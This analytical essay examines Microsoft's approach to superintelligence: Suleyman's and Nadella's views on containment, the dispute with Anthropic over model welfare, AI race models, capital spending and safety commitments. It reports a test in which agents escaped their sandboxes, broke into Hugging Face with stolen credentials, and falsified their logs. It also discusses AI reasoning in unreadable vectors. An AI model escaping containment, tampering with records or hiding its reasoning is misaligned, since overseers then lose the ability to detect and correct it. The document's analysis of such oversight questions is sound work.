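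In this case, then, Microsoft's "domain-specific" system is a general model with a narrow job. MAI-DxO limits what the model may do, but the model keeps all its other abilities, and anyone with access to o3 could use it without the panel. Other researchers can also rebuild the panel around a different model, as *GraphDx* (2026) did with DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3, so Microsoft's restrictions apply only to its own version.

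Microsoft could train a model mainly on medicine, and the Mayo project may partly do this. But the model would still need to understand language, families, workplaces and people who are embarrassed to tell the truth, since all of these affect diagnosis. A narrow system also isn't necessarily safe, since an AI that knew only virology could be among the most dangerous ever built.

Limits on what a system may do are still worth having. If an AI can only ask questions, request tests and name a disease, it can do harm mainly by being wrong, and a doctor has a chance to catch the error. That protection weakens as companies give AI more work to do on its own, and they expect most of the money to come from that kind of work.

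### Who sets the limits, and who would notice a breach?

Suleyman asks in the essay who should judge whether a company is building AI for humanity's benefit, but doesn't answer the question. He welcomes oversight and laws, but doesn't name a regulator that could overrule Microsoft or a test result that would make the company stop.

Nadella was more specific about deployed systems in February 2025. He told Patel that even the most powerful AI would work with authority delegated by a person, who would be liable for what it did. He wanted companies to monitor AI much as they monitor software for cyberattacks, and to deploy it only where they could govern its scope and scale. He also said Microsoft set aside computing power for alignment work.

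Patel asked Nadella what assurance he would need before agents worked for weeks inside a large company. Nadella suggested a sandbox, an environment that a program can't leave. Patel objected that models could already search the web. Nadella answered that a company could still control where a model's code runs and whether it disappears once the job is done. He thought AI with a physical body might need a higher standard.

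His approach starts with where a system runs and who is responsible for it, while Suleyman's starts with what a company should build at all. A careful company would need both approaches, but an incident in July 2026 exposed weaknesses in each.

In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked about 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, to score as highly as possible on a benchmark. The agents set up a message board inside an internal software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet and break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also falsified transcripts of their commands and edited their logs.

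Giving the agents a narrow task didn't keep their behaviour narrow. The sandbox failed, and the agents tampered with records that people would use to discover the failure. Companies can make such tampering harder by keeping logs on a system that agents can't reach, but someone still has to read them in time. Nadella's main safeguard would have come too late, because this happened in a test, before anything was deployed to a customer.

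### What would Microsoft give up?

Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Suleyman was prepared to give up some capability so that people stay in control, and called this "a very tough tradeoff". Suleyman said that accelerating no matter what would be "a crazy suicide mission".

The clearest example in the interview is language. Models compute with long lists of numbers called vectors, and developers could let them reason or communicate with each other in vectors instead of sentences. That might be faster and carry more information, but no one could read the vectors. Suleyman wants models to use language that people understand, even if that reduces performance somewhat. Nadella took up the same idea in November 2026 when he called for a ban on models with unreadable reasoning.

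Restrictions on autonomy would also slow agents down. If an agent needs approval at five points in a task and each approval takes two hours, an hour of work takes eleven hours. A competitor's agent that needs no approval would look much better in a demonstration. Suleyman recognises this as a collective-action problem, since less safe systems may develop faster.

The hardest choice is whether to let AI improve itself. His case for permanent containment rests on the danger of self-improving systems, so giving up self-improvement would remove much of the problem. He has promised in general terms to sacrifice capability, but when he launched the team he told Axios that Microsoft was pursuing self-improvement as well, and that deciding when to let systems learn on their own was "a difficult one to manage".

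Microsoft may lose less from caution than its rivals would. Albergotti argues that Microsoft's business customers "would be happy with average intelligence with superhuman reliability", because they can't hand important work to software that behaves unpredictably. That would make control a selling point for Microsoft. Albergotti still thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine, since he was talking about these dangers long before ChatGPT.

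Some of Suleyman's critics want AI to develop faster, while others want it to go much slower. Albergotti quotes a manifesto from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. A delay could indeed lead to some deaths if MAI-DxO works as well in hospitals as it does on paper. Suleyman replies that he is an accelerationist too. He told Goldman and Kahn that companies should go as fast as possible "within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us". On the other side, hundreds of prominent people had called for a ban on superintelligence a month before his essay.

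Goldman and Kahn themselves consider superintelligence "better marketing than science" for now. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacks the industry's story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep people safe from it. Suleyman only partly fits this description, because he asks whether the world should turn away from superintelligence and says nobody knows how to guarantee its safety. But Microsoft is building it, and so far the company has set its own limits.

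### Helping people or doing their jobs?

In his essay, Suleyman promises AI that will "support and grow human roles, not take them away". In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with a modest set of specialised tools. Companies could build a separate system for each profession, but a single model that could do most of the work in all of them would be general by any ordinary standard.

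He could reply that automating tasks doesn't abolish jobs. King and Nori argue this about medicine, where they expect doctors to keep dealing with uncertainty and winning patients' trust even after AI becomes better at diagnosis. Software offers some support too, since AI has multiplied the amount of code developers write but raised the number of finished releases much less. But the distinction is little help to an employee whose job consists mostly of the automated tasks. HSI is meant to keep humanity in charge of AI, which doesn't require keeping a particular accountant employed.

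### AI that seems conscious

Suleyman wants AI to stay subordinate, and since 2025 he has argued that this requires it not to seem like a person. In an essay that August, he worried that many people would believe in the illusion of "seemingly conscious AI" strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Willison (2025) quotes his summary, "We must build AI for people; not to be a digital person." In his view, a model should present itself only as an AI and not claim feelings such as shame or jealousy.

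He thinks the appearance of consciousness in AI harms people whether or not the AI is conscious. He expects it to worsen delusions and dependence and to complicate existing struggles for rights (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*).

This is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's own plans and language. A companion that remembers its user's life and offers support will seem like a person to many users, however often it says it isn't one. Suleyman has also described AI as a "digital species", as he recalls in Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI Chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says "it's crazy to actually declare*. Nadella had used a similar phrase in his 2017 book. When Patel reminded him of it in 2025, Nadella said that people would need to be able to trust AI before anyone claimed it was as big as a species.

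### The dispute with Anthropic

On 16 September 2026 Suleyman turned this general warning into an attack on Anthropic. The company trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it published in January. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and that the question is "live enough to warrant caution". Anthropic also encourages Claude to approach its own existence with curiosity.

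Suleyman objects that this is circular. Anthropic teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, Claude does so, and people then treat its words as a sign that it may have one. He also thinks the constitution teaches Claude to imitate a person with preferences and a sense of self. He argues that consciousness is probably biological because it seems to have evolved to keep living bodies alive, and a language model has no body to maintain. Colin Allen, a philosopher who studies animal and machine minds, also told Metz (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike*, that today's AI resembles the brain only in small ways.

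His practical fear is loss of control. He asks readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also believed people were violating their rights. *Sympathy for the Model or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk* makes the related argument that a perfectly aligned AI would want only what is good for people, so telling Claude it may have interests of its own suggests that it may be selfish, and Claude may learn to behave selfishly as a result.

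Anthropic did not respond to Metz's request for comment, but its policies reflect its position. It regards machine consciousness as an open question, and in 2024 it hired a researcher to study model welfare. It lets some Claude models end a conversation in rare cases when a user is abusive. In February 2026, after retiring Claude Opus 3, Anthropic interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog because the model had asked to keep sharing its reflections.

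These measures have little downside. Losing an abusive conversation harms almost nobody, so even a small chance that Claude can suffer might justify letting it leave. Suleyman would answer that the real harm comes from what the model learns about its own status. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on the passages about welfare, and comparing how often each resists being shut down or hides what it is doing. Neither side has yet settled the question with such evidence.

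His charge of circularity is sound, but it applies equally to the AI he wants. If a company trains a model to deny having feelings, the denial is no better evidence than Claude's uncertainty. *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI Post* objects that he offers no test that could show whether a system is conscious. He does propose a way to avoid the circularity, according to Mint's *'Will have disastrous impact on humanity'*. Companies would keep speculation about a model's inner life out of its training and publish it separately for public review. They would also spend more on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

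Suleyman also objects that, under the constitution, Claude may act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse some instructions, including Anthropic's. Such refusals make a model harder for its maker to control, but a model that never refuses is only as safe as the person giving the orders. Suleyman's ideal of a subordinate AI leaves open what it should do when that person wants something terrible.

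He softened his position a little on 1 November, writing that he had seen no evidence of consciousness in AI but would change his mind if some appeared, and that companies must publish any such evidence at once. Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until they could design it out. Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if…* adds that he thinks a conscious AI would compete with people for energy, computing power and money.

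That promise brings him closer to Anthropic's position. To disclose evidence of consciousness or stop because of it, a company needs someone to look for it, which is a large part of what a model-welfare researcher does. He and Anthropic still disagree about whether a company should tell the model about the question of its consciousness, and whether the company should act before it has an answer.

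In October Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. An interviewer later asked Suleyman whether Microsoft would do something similar, and he replied, "No. Not while I'm around," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous". Microsoft nevertheless offers Claude to its customers through Copilot and Foundry.

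## Has doubt about a single winner made Microsoft race less?

A company that expects one firm to win the whole AI market has good reason to hurry, even if that means testing its models less. It has less reason to hurry if it expects several winners, because it could come second and still succeed. If Microsoft's leaders act on what they say about AGI, their views should affect how fast the company builds and how much risk it accepts.

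### Why the size of the prize affects safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 scores 0.3 higher than an equally capable rival that takes every precaution, but it runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster if it wins.

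Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, called "enmity", can reflect commercial loss as well as hatred. If second place is worth 60 per cent as much as first, *e* is 0.4; if it is worth nothing, *e* is 1 and a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But lowering safety also adds a risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n* with *n* equal teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

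With µ set to 1, the formula gives these risks:

| Loss from a rival's success (*e*) | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |

These percentages show that teams are more careful when they lose less by coming second and when there are fewer teams. They are not estimates of any real danger.

The race can also leave every team worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits, and it includes a formula for each team's expected gain. For two teams with *e* at 1, the formula gives each team 0.25 if they race and 0.5 if both take every precaution. Neither can count on the other to take every precaution, because a team can improve its own prospects by cutting safety slightly while its rival stays careful.

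### More winners, but also more competitors

Nadella's world of many models would change two of these numbers, with opposite effects on the risk. Losing would hurt less, which lowers *e*, but more companies would compete, which raises *n*. In the simplest version, the risk depends only on *e* times *n*. Five teams with *e* at 0.4 run the same 50 per cent risk as two teams with *e* at 1, so five teams are safer than those two only if *e* falls below 0.4. With ten teams, *e* would have to fall below 0.2.

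Microsoft itself adds to the number of competitors by training advanced models. When *e* is 0.5, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent.

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When capability counts for much more than shortcuts, with µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

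AI companies know a good deal about each other because they publish test results and sell access to their models. In the version where everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to 1. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.2. A close follower therefore makes the leader less careful, even if the follower never wins.

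Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. There, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). This is probably because a company won't hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. The newer work is closer to that of Armstrong and colleagues on the number of competitors. The same paper cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

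### Where Microsoft held back

Microsoft leased data-centre sites aggressively in 2023, then gave up several of them in the second half of 2024. Before this pause, Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. By November 2025 it expected about 9.5, roughly a quarter less. The difference is about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

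Nadella gave several reasons in Patel's interview that month. He was reluctant to rely on a single model company as a customer. He also didn't want to buy too many Nvidia chips of one generation and then spend four or five years writing off their cost, because newer chips would need different power and cooling.

Dylan Patel asked why Microsoft hadn't built the sites anyway and used them for Azure and its own software. Nadella replied that he might want the capacity in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates instead. He said he would rather spread construction over 2027 and 2028 than overbuild in 2027, and denied that Microsoft had lost interest in building.

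The pause probably did little to slow the industry. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over some of the sites, according to Dylan Patel. He expected Oracle to grow from a fifth of Microsoft's size to larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027. Microsoft was soon renting capacity from Oracle and from smaller suppliers such as Nebius and Lambda.

Nadella's general rule was that a company may build ahead of demand if it has a realistic plan for who will use the capacity. But he exempted research computing, which he wanted to treat as ordinary research spending. He suggested that it might grow tenfold every 16 months to two years, well before such spending became conventional. A company racing to superintelligence would need research computing most, so his rule limits Azure's expansion much more than it limits a race.

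Suleyman described a different kind of restraint in April 2025, when he told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was to build models three to six months behind the frontier. He justified this on grounds of cost rather than safety, saying it was cheaper to let others go first and then make a model for the particular uses Microsoft had in mind.

Whether following is safe depends on how the follower tries to catch up. In the race model with public capabilities, a close follower puts pressure on the leader only because it might cut its own safety to get ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in that position. Players chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done.

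A player in an experiment doesn't have lawyers, customers or a safety department, so the result may not carry over to a company. Still, it suggests that following is least dangerous while the follower is content with its place. Microsoft could be content in 2025 because it had OpenAI's models to fall back on, but by June 2026 it had lost ground in coding and lacked a competitive frontier model of its own.

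### Where Microsoft sped up

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a group of very large AI data centres. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud and AI engineering, told the two Patels that the company had tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. Fairwater 2, near Atlanta, would provide about ten times the capacity OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Microsoft plans to link it to a neighbouring site and to others in Wisconsin, so a single training job can use all of them. The connected buildings would have more than 2 gigawatts of capacity in total.

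Microsoft would not build data centres like these if it expected AI progress to stop. Nadella said the buildings would also generate training data and serve customers, so Microsoft risks less if it is wrong about training. Still, Fairwater 2 was the most powerful AI data centre in the world when he showed it to his visitors, a year after Microsoft had given up the other sites.

Microsoft's total spending has also risen steeply. Patel noted in November 2025 that its capital spending had roughly tripled in two years. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, 30 per cent more than a year earlier, and Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* reports that the company expects to spend $50 billion in the following quarter.

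*微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion in the whole of 2026, though it is unclear whether this means the calendar year or the financial year ending in June 2027. The figure is about twice the $80 billion that Patel cited in February 2025. Microsoft also added 24 data centres in the September quarter.

Microsoft has also changed what it buys. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that short-lived assets, mainly chips, made up about 75 per cent of capital spending in the September quarter, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier.

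| Microsoft's capital spending | Quarter to September 2025 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other short-lived assets | about $17 billion | about $34 billion |
| Buildings and other long-lived assets | about $17 billion | about $11 billion |
| Total | about $35 billion | $45.2 billion |

Spending on chips nearly doubled, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell by about a third. These figures are approximate because the table's split comes from rounded percentages. Nadella's rule would produce this pattern, because a company that waits for demand will fill its existing buildings before committing to many more. But a company in a hurry would also buy chips, and might rent buildings to save time.

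The total was also more than $5 billion below analysts' forecasts. ChannelNews reports that Microsoft still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow, the money left after investment, more than twice what analysts expected. It used some of its cash to repay debt. 财联社 contrasts Microsoft with other hyperscalers, whose free cash flow has turned negative. Microsoft is spending heavily but less recklessly than its competitors, at least by this measure.

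### MAI's models

Microsoft has also built its own models faster since it launched its superintelligence team in November 2025. Its 2025 text model used only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Nadella called very small. The model's results on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, are the best independent evidence of how good MAI's models were at the start.

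| Model | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Text model, 2025 | 13th on the Arena at launch, 36th about two months later | Nadella and Patel |
| Image model, 2025 | 9th on the Arena for images | Nadella |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | About level with DeepSeek V3.2, before tuning | The Decoder |
| MAI Code 2, November 2026 | 98 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40 per cent of the price | Microsoft AI |
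| MAI Cyber 2 Flash, November 2026 | Better than GPT-6 Astra on one security test, at less than 2 per cent of the cost | Microsoft AI |

The text model's fall from 13th to 36th suggests how quickly a follower loses its place. MAI was closer to the leading companies a year later, if its own figures are right. It released seven models on 17 November 2026. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that Code 2 achieves 96 per cent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5 per cent of the price.

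A model that does 98 per cent as well on a test may not be 98 per cent as useful. The last few points may come from the hardest tasks, and customers have paid Anthropic a great deal for those. But the coding comparisons fit Suleyman's 2025 plan, because Code 2 comes slightly behind the leaders and costs much less. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Sol by the day of the announcement, so Microsoft was comparing Code 2 with OpenAI's previous version.

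Cyber 2 Flash fits less well with the plan of following. If independent tests confirm Microsoft's result, the company has a model that beats one of the best general models at a potentially dangerous kind of work. That is close to the superintelligence Suleyman says he wants, which is very capable within one field. It could also help an attacker if Microsoft's controls failed.

Nadella explained MAI's purpose most clearly in his interview with Patel. He said Microsoft would use OpenAI's models as much as it could and avoid spending its own computing power on similar ones. MAI would make cheaper or faster models for Microsoft's products, and its researchers would prepare for the breakthroughs still needed for superintelligence, which he guessed would number five to eight. He promised a "world-class superintelligence team." Only the work on cheaper models resembles a strategy of following other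 companies, because the breakthroughs haven't been made yet and so can't be copied.

### What has Microsoft promised on safety?

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, is the commitment most likely to slow the company down. It covers advanced autonomy, offensive cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff check Microsoft's most capable models for these abilities and rate the risk from low to critical. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough, but it decides for itself what counts as enough.

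In September 2026 Microsoft added a code of conduct for its own models and opened it to public comment (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). As 陆 summarises it, MAI models must not resist or evade human control, exceed the authority people give them, or adopt goals of their own. These rules put Suleyman's idea of a subordinate AI into practice, but they apply to how a model behaves rather than how fast Microsoft builds the next one.

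That month, several industry leaders called for slower development. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Nadella also asked for broader access to AI and for businesses to have more control over the models they use.

His support that month for "deliberate pacing" may be sincere, but a slower pace would hurt Microsoft less than OpenAI or Anthropic. MAI's general models are behind theirs, so a pause at the frontier would give it time to catch up. Microsoft could keep renting out today's models through Azure during the pause. But a long pause would make Fairwater harder to pay for, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would probably lose value.

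Microsoft did not sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Nadella attended the lunch where President Trump and six technology executives agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The signers came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon didn't sign either.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four things that signers agreed to have:

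- internal controls on what their models can do, including controls to stop a model from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It originally had no deadlines, but the signers later met officials and agreed on some, including the end of 2026 for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum controls in place. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Microsoft was not at that meeting.

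It is hard to infer much from Microsoft's missing signature. Microsoft could say that it doesn't lead in frontier models, but Nvidia, best known for its chips, signed. The accord also covers companies that deploy frontier models, which Microsoft does on a very large scale. Signing would not have forced Microsoft to slow down. It can still hire an outside auditor, but it has not joined OpenAI and Anthropic in making a dated public promise to do so.

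Seven weeks later Microsoft started its own project, the AI Transparency Initiative, with more than 40 organisations including Adobe, KPMG and Mastercard. They plan to develop open standards for recording what an AI agent was asked to do, what data it used and what it did. Microsoft (2026) argues that agents "cannot be the sole source of truth about their own behavior", so customers should be able to check an agent's account against separate records. For example, if an agent reports that it opened three files, a bank could check this against the bank's own log of file access.

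This would have helped against the agents that edited their own logs in July. It would also help Microsoft, which sells security software and wants customers to be able to switch models without rebuilding their controls. The project deals with AI already in use and does not limit the size or speed of the next training run.

### Belief, contract or cost?

Microsoft's restraint in building models seems to have come more from its contract with OpenAI than from any doubts Nadella had about the race. The contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until 28 October 2025, so the company could not have joined an open race to AGI when Suleyman told CNBC that April that it would stay behind the frontier. He announced the superintelligence team only nine days after the restriction ended.

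Access to OpenAI's models also made restraint easier, because Microsoft could sell products based on some of the world's best models without paying for all the research behind them. Nadella might have made the same decision even if he had expected one company to win, because Microsoft owned part of OpenAI, which then looked most likely to win.

In the race model's terms, those arrangements gave Microsoft a low *e*. If OpenAI won, Microsoft would share the profit, and if Anthropic won, Microsoft would at least have sold it computing power. A company in that position has less reason to cut safety than one whose only product is its model, whatever its chief executive believes about the market.

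The dropped leases are better evidence that the belief mattered. Nadella turned down business with a single model company partly because he expected many models to need Azure. If he had been convinced that OpenAI would win everything, he would have had a reason to build whatever it asked for, although OpenAI might still have left once it could build for itself. He would have worried about chips and location under either belief, so his view of the market was probably one of several causes.

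The change in Nadella's tone offers a rough test. If his doubt about a single winner had been restraining Microsoft, his fear of one in 2026 should have made it race harder. But growth in capital spending slowed as the warnings became stronger. It averaged about 73 per cent a year in the two years to late 2025, if Patel's "tripled" is accurate, and fell to 30 per cent in the year to September 2026. MAI released more models over the same period, which fits the prediction better, but it had also just gained the freedom and the staff to do so.

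This test has weaknesses. Microsoft already spends $35 billion a quarter, so it can't triple its spending as easily as a smaller company could, and shortages of chips and electricity limit what it can build. It may also have decided on much of its 2026 spending before Nadella changed his tone.

Nadella's views may be more a result of Microsoft's position in the race than a cause of it. A company without a leading model has a strong incentive to believe that leading models are replaceable, and a company that loses customers to Anthropic has reason to fear it.

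Spending is also only an indirect measure of the kind of racing that Armstrong and colleagues worried about. Running customers' work in a data centre doesn't by itself make anyone less safe, and a small team could do great harm by skipping a test. Safety depends most on what Microsoft does when a test result gives it reason to delay a launch, and most of those decisions happen inside the company. The best evidence of restraint would be a powerful model that Microsoft held back on safety grounds while a competitor released a similar one.
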